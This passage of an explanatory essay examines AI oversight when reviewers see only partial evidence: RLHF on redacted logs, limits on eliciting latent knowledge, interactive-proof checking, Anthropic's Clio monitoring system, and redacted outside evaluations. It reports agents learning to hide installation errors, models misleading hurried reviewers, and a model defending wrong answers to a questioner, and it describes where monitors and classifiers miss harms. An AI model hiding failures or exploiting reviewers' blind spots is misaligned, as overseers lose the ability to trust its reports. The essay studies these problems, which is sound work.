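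The agent should stop if CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time. But as long as the installation can succeed, ordinary RLHF won't train the agent to stop, however much the reviewer suspects hidden errors. Attempting the installation and hiding any errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better to the reviewer.

A predictable redaction rule has the same effect as the command that hides errors. If a company always masks file names, for instance, reviewers can't object when an agent changes the wrong file, so training on their verdicts won't discourage that mistake. Redacted evidence that is good enough for measuring a model's current behavior may therefore be unsafe for training it.

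The examples are tiny, and Lang and colleagues ran them with a simulated reviewer that calculated averages exactly. Some evidence comes from more realistic tests. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only between the camera and the ball, because it appeared to be holding the ball. The paper also cites later work in which language models misled people who had too little time or skill to check the models' answers and programs properly.

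### Correcting for what the reviewer can't see

Software that was given the beliefs of the robot hand's reviewers could correct for their mistake by counting their praise as praise for grasping the ball, not for hovering in front of it. Lang and colleagues tested this kind of correction in four versions of their installation examples, giving the software the simulated reviewer's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four versions, and the corrected method chose the right one in three.

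The fourth failed because the reviewer's choices didn't contain enough information. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent added the command that hides errors. The software can therefore learn only the average value the reviewer places on these two kinds of success. If the reviewer thinks they are equally likely, adding 100 points to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other would leave every choice unchanged. The software could wrongly infer that the reviewer places a high value on installations with that command, and more feedback would not correct the mistake. One of the three successes had the same problem, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

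The other two successes were more than luck. In those versions, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install a package called NumPy. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long, detailed log that the reviewer dislikes. Silence could therefore mean that the agent installed NumPy or that it stopped after Python. Ordinary RLHF teaches the agent the wrong behavior whether or not the reviewer trusts silence. When installation works half the time and the reviewer thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, the agent learns not to install NumPy. If the reviewer thinks the chance is lower, the agent learns to produce the long log.

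The corrected method works because the software can infer the value of stopping from the reviewer's other choices. The value of the silent log is a weighted average of the values of stopping and succeeding, with known weights, so the software can then calculate the value of success. For the two kinds of successful CUDA installation, it knows only their average value, so it can't calculate the value of each.

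Lang and colleagues give a general test of whether feedback based on partial evidence shows what the reviewer wants. The feedback is ambiguous if changing the values the reviewer gives to different events could alter the true returns but leave every log's apparent return the same, because the reviewer would make the same choices before and after the change. If no such change exists, unlimited feedback determines what the reviewer wants, up to a constant added to every return. The software's model of the reviewer's beliefs can then be slightly wrong without causing large errors.

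Obtaining such a model is the hard part, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody holds a probability for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré suggest modelling beliefs about a smaller number of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. They also show that the model doesn't have to match the reviewer's own features exactly, as long as it can represent any values and feedback that fit the reviewer's true beliefs. They propose building such models from large AI models but haven't tested this. A company could start more simply, by asking reviewers what they think the grey bars hide and comparing their answers with the originals.

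Reviewers could also check the originals some of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest combining feedback on partial evidence, which is easier to collect, with feedback on full evidence. In the CUDA example, a reviewer who sometimes saw the commands as well as the log would reveal how much they dislike hidden errors.

### Asking the AI what is hidden

The AI usually knows what the redaction removed, but training it with feedback on its answers can't guarantee that it will tell the reviewer honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this limit on feedback in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about weather reports, and the developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind but have no record of sunshine. An honest AI would give its own best guess about sunshine, while another AI might give whatever answer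 the developers would judge to be true. Both give the same answers to every question the developers can check, so they receive the same feedback.

The developers can't tell the two AIs apart, much as a reviewer can't tell apart two originals that look the same after redaction. Their feedback can be right every time and still not determine which AI they get. The theorem doesn't show that the dishonest AI is more likely. It also covers only training that depends on the AI's behaviour, so methods that examine the AI's internal workings might do better.

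*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how much its evaluator can see. Developers would then ask it to answer as if its evaluator could see everything. This might work if the model learns the right pattern from weaker and stronger evaluators, but feedback alone can't guarantee that it will.

### Checking a claim without seeing everything

A reviewer may not need to trust the AI's report if they can test it. In computer science, an interactive proof lets a powerful but untrusted prover convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adapts the idea to a person checking a language model's claim. The person asks for one detail at a time and checks it, without seeing how the model works. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it only after enough checks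 have passed.

The guarantee depends on three numbers:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, whatever the AI answers.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an answer good enough to check.

Even if every mistake by the person lets a false claim through, a check passes a false claim with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The chance of accepting a false claim after all the checks is at most the product of these probabilities. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of a × c over all the checks. Adding checks therefore makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim more chances to fail by accident.

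In one example, an AI has multiplied two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, and the reviewer wants to know whether the result is right. The reviewer can multiply each table by a random column of zeros and ones and compare two short lists of numbers. If the result is wrong, each check exposes the error at least half the time. The reviewer aims to accept a wrong result at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time.

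| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong result | Lowest chance of accepting a right result |
|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Redoing the whole multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |

Five checks meet both targets. Four would let through too many wrong results, and six would reject too many right ones. Redoing the full multiplication narrowly misses the first target, because the researchers assume that people are more likely to make mistakes in a long calculation. But their figures for human reliability are illustrative, and if the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, it would meet both targets too.

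Another of their examples is closer to an audit. An AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, meaning it meets 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1% chance of testing it. If the reviewer carries out 90% of checks correctly, a schedule would have to pass 332 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad one down to 5%. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule would then be practically zero, because the reviewer would almost certainly make a mistake in one of the checks. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far less work.

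An auditor who samples a company's logs would have just as much trouble catching a single terrible conversation. Common violations are much easier to catch. If at least 3% of the logs break a rule, a random sample of 99 will include a violation at least 95% of the time. But an auditor who rejects a company's claim after one violation will often reject a true claim. If the company says that fewer than 3% of its logs break the rule and the true figure is 1%, the sample will still include a violation 63% of the time. To test a claim about a rate, an auditor would do better to allow a set number of violations in the sample.

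### How realistic the conditions are

The first condition, that q is known, is realistic when the reviewer has a complete list of things to check, picks from it at random, and compares the answers with records that neither the AI nor the company can alter. An auditor who draws logs at random from a complete and fixed archive comes close to meeting these requirements. If the company chooses the excerpts instead, the auditor doesn't know q, because the company can reduce the chance of finding a violation to zero.

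Many judgments about AI outputs don't fit this framework. It requires a claim that is definitely true or false, which rules out contested questions such as whether a joke is hateful. It also requires evidence to be available on request, which fixed redaction may prevent.

Nobody has measured c for human reviewers. An average success rate would not be enough, because the guarantee must hold even when the AI's wording makes accurate answers hard to check. Existing evidence on splitting up a review is discouraging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

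The researchers ran simulations in which one language model questioned another in ordinary dialogue rather than through prescribed checks. When they told a model to defend a wrong answer to a difficult science question, the questioner accepted it in 12 of 198 cases. It accepted 18 of 198 when the defender was also told that the questioner was a smaller model, though that increase could be due to chance. With a harder set of questions and no instruction to deceive, the same questioner accepted 32% of wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of right ones, so its acceptance did not indicate that an answer was right.

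Some interactive proofs are also attractive to companies with secrets because they are zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. An auditor could in principle confirm that a company had followed a rule without seeing its logs or code. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves that a zero-knowledge review stays zero-knowledge if the reviewer stops once enough checks have passed. But the paper doesn't construct such a review for conversations with a language model. Its schedule and multiplication examples are zero-knowledge only trivially, because the reviewer already has all the information.

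## How AI conversations and company evidence are reviewed in practice

AI companies describe review arrangements that are much simpler than interactive proofs. Some staff see only summaries written by a model. Other reviewers read conversations after software has removed account details. Outside evaluators may see almost everything, but the company controls how much of their evidence the public can read.

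### Reading summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out what people use its chatbot, Claude, for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain that human readers would intrude on users' privacy, might see distressing material, and could never keep up with millions of messages a day. Clio works in six steps:

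1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups similar answers together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example.
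4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again leaving out private details.
5. A model grades each summary for privacy and removes any group whose summary contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, which staff can explore on a map.

A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. A person who spent 15 seconds on each would need more than 400 hours.

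To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats are probably harder to sort, because people change the subject. The test measured whether Clio recognises topics, which is a different task from recognising violations.

For the user who asked about doubling a heart medicine, a summary might reveal that the question was about medicine, which the masked transcript hid. But it might leave out the chatbot's failure to refer the user to a doctor, and the conversation would then be grouped with many harmless ones about medicines. Analysts can have the model score how worrying each conversation is, but then they are relying on the model's judgment of conversations they haven't seen.

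To test privacy, the researchers ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. Their definition of private information was broad, including information about a village of 100 people or a business of 15. However, the strength of this evidence depends more on the number of summaries than on the number of conversations. If every group had to contain at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 summaries, and finding no leaks in 100 is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3%.

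Models also carry out three of the four privacy steps, so a private detail that one step misses may get past the others. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The remaining step, a minimum group size, would give little protection if one person controlled nearly all the accounts in a group, because the summary could then reveal a good deal about the few genuine users.

### When Anthropic's staff open a conversation

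The privacy results don't apply when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, which is the use that most resembles content review. In these runs, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A model carries out the first review, and if a group looks suspicious, designated members of the safety team may read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

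In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a reviewer who read any one of them in full would have been right to pass it. Staff investigated the accounts, found that someone was coordinating them, and removed them. For this kind of abuse, a summary of many conversations was better evidence than the full text of any one.

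Clio is much worse at finding rare violations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for identifying a single example of extreme misuse. Even with the minimum group size switched off, one request for help with a chemical weapon could end up in a large group about chemistry homework, and reviewers couldn't tell from the group's title that it was there. The model may also misread sarcasm or slang, and Clio cannot detect a harmful project that someone has divided among several companies' chatbots. The researchers therefore say that Clio can't prove a type of misuse is absent.

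Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes by its safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and wrongly flagged job-application advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

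These are useful leads, but the reference label was another model's rating. If Claude and the classifiers miss the same kind of harm, the group will look safe on both measures.

Neither the topic test nor the privacy audit measured whether staff reach the same decision from a summary as they would from the conversation. Anthropic could test this by choosing conversations its staff have already judged and showing only the summaries to colleagues who haven't read the conversations. The sample would have to include conversations from groups that looked harmless, since staff would miss violations there.

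Other companies have built similar systems. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used software to label users' messages, which they did not read themselves. They checked the software's labels against human labels on a public set of conversations. Google researchers designed *Urania* (2025) to provide differential privacy, a formal guarantee that Clio lacks. It limits how much any one user's data can change the published result. This protects users well, but it also means that one terrible conversation can hardly affect what the analysts see.

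### Reading conversations without names

In 2025 Google told users of its Gemini chatbot that it disconnected a sample of chats from users' accounts and then had human reviewers, including some from outside companies, read them. It also warned users not to enter confidential information.

The warning makes sense, because disconnecting a chat from an account doesn't remove what the user typed. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors who rated chats for Meta had seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. Meta replied that it had strict policies on access to personal data. Both accounts could be true, since limiting who may read a chat doesn't remove the personal details in it. Reviewers probably lose little accuracy when a chat is only disconnected from the account, because they still see the whole exchange, but users get less protection than they may expect.

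The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted ChatGPT conversations to find out how often the model reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, but later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case and that handing it over would invade users' privacy. The publishers replied that OpenAI would remove the identifying details and that a protective order restricted who could see the rest. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that even conversations without copied text could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January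 2026.

By OpenAI's figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant. If the publishers had received only those, they would not have known how many relevant conversations OpenAI's search had missed. The judges in the hidden-story experiments had the same difficulty when a single advocate chose the quotations. Removing users' identities is much less of a problem for the publishers, because their claim doesn't depend on who asked for an article.

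Masking could still damage the evidence, because news articles are full of names. If the software replaces names inside a copied passage, a text-matching program may no longer match the passage to the article. OpenAI has both versions of the logs, so it could run the same program on each and count the matches that masking removes.

### When only the evaluator sees the original

An AI company can also let an outside evaluator see its confidential material and publish conclusions about it. By October 2026, when Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators*, it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

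Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to the terms it announced. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Those are stated policies, and the best-documented outcome so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about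 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

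The redactions didn't make METR's own judgment less accurate, because its staff had seen the originals. They limited what the report's readers could see, including politicians, investors and other scientists. These readers are a little like the judge in a consultancy experiment, who hears from only one person who has read the story. METR is a much better source than a consultant who may be lying, because it had no assigned answer to defend. But the company under assessment decided which of METR's evidence readers could see.

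METR reports that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Readers who can't see that evidence therefore have to trust METR's scientific judgment as well as its honesty.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers shouldn't have to do this. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for scientists to form their own views. Outside scientists have less to gain from fast progress, Cotra argues, and publishing the evidence would let the public tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones. Cotra concedes that companies' secrets make full transparency impossible, but the November report still falls well short of what Cotra asks for.

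### One report in two versions

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a rare case where the public version can be compared with what an evaluator read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

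METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was compatible with that number, but a reader could just as easily have assumed 1.3.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

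The public version conveyed the overall risk correctly but was misleading about the threshold. This is only one case, and nobody tested what readers concluded, but it suggests that a small omission can matter a great deal when a figure is close to a limit.

### How redactions differ between reports

METR's November 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was unusual because METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, 2025). It found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) later saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from a similar report on Opus 4.6, and assessed the cuts on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. In both cases METR could check whether the redactions were justified, which readers of the redacted reports could not do.

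Three other cases show how much the arrangement can vary. Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, has listed what METR removed from the published version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered the risk report Anthropic published in February 2026.

| Subject | What readers did not get | What METR said about it |
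|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report | It had no effect on the conclusions or tone |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Redacted details | None were important to the conclusions, except where the report notes them |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised | METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate |
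| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR describes all the redactions that were important to its conclusions |

The third row shows why counting redactions is a poor way to judge a report. In that case, Anthropic didn't ask for any specific redactions to be assessed, yet the report relied substantially on evidence that readers couldn't see. A company doesn't need to redact evidence that it never put in the report. An evaluator's statement about redactions is therefore more useful if it also covers evidence that the company summarised or left out.

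### What readers can still check

Readers of the November assessment can examine the benchmark estimate, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

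METR's overall estimate of how fast progress is was about two, and it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. That range is nearly as wide as the one from the benchmark analysis alone. The two ranges measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the hidden evidence did little to narrow the estimate. Readers may therefore have lost less on this question than the amount of redaction implies.

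Readers have much less evidence about what caused the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Benchmark scores can't confirm AI's share, because they measure how much models improved and not why. Readers also can't check whether the acceleration is likely to continue, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

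Mowshowitz reads the public report as only the case METR was allowed to make, and thinks METR is hinting at a stronger one. He may be right, but METR found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous, and a worried reader may fill in the gaps, as people did with blurred pictures.

Even partial disclosure can change what readers conclude. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The report also includes scores from models that Anthropic hadn't released, which make that argument hard to sustain. Those scores may have been more useful to readers than several pages of general assurance.

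Readers can also compare the report with other public documents. Cotra, who hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, read it alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold. Four days later, on November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This is some evidence that an informed reader can reach a sound conclusion from a heavily redacted report, although Cotra knows the subject and METR's methods far better than most readers.

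The evaluator's independence is easier to check than its evidence. Anthropic didn't pay METR for the assessment but let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. These facts make a biased verdict less likely, but an independent evaluator can still misread ambiguous evidence.

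If a second evaluator with the same access read the confidential material separately, and both teams recorded their estimates before comparing them, readers would learn how much the verdict depended on who made it. METR could also measure how redaction affects readers' estimates. It could ask some outside experts to estimate the acceleration from the public report and others to estimate it from the full version under a confidentiality agreement, then publish both sets of estimates. This would reveal little about the hidden evidence beyond whether it suggests more or less acceleration.

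### Parliament asks for the unredacted report

In late November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused by letter on December 4, giving the same reason METR had already published, that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

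Anthropic's reason is partly convincing. If AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing the methods behind the acceleration could make it worse. This is different from hiding something embarrassing, and White's letter says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. But the information is also commercially valuable to Anthropic, and readers can't tell how much of the redaction served safety and how much protected the company's lead.

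Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this didn't rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Mowshowitz had suggested that the US Congress should see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

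Byrne's distinction is a good one because, in the letter, White explains why competitors shouldn't see the evidence but gives no separate reason for keeping it from a committee that would be bound to secrecy. Anthropic could reasonably worry that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and the politicians would probably need technical advisers to interpret what they read. The committee could limit the risk of a leak by sending one or two advisers to read the report at Anthropic's offices, without taking copies away. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11.
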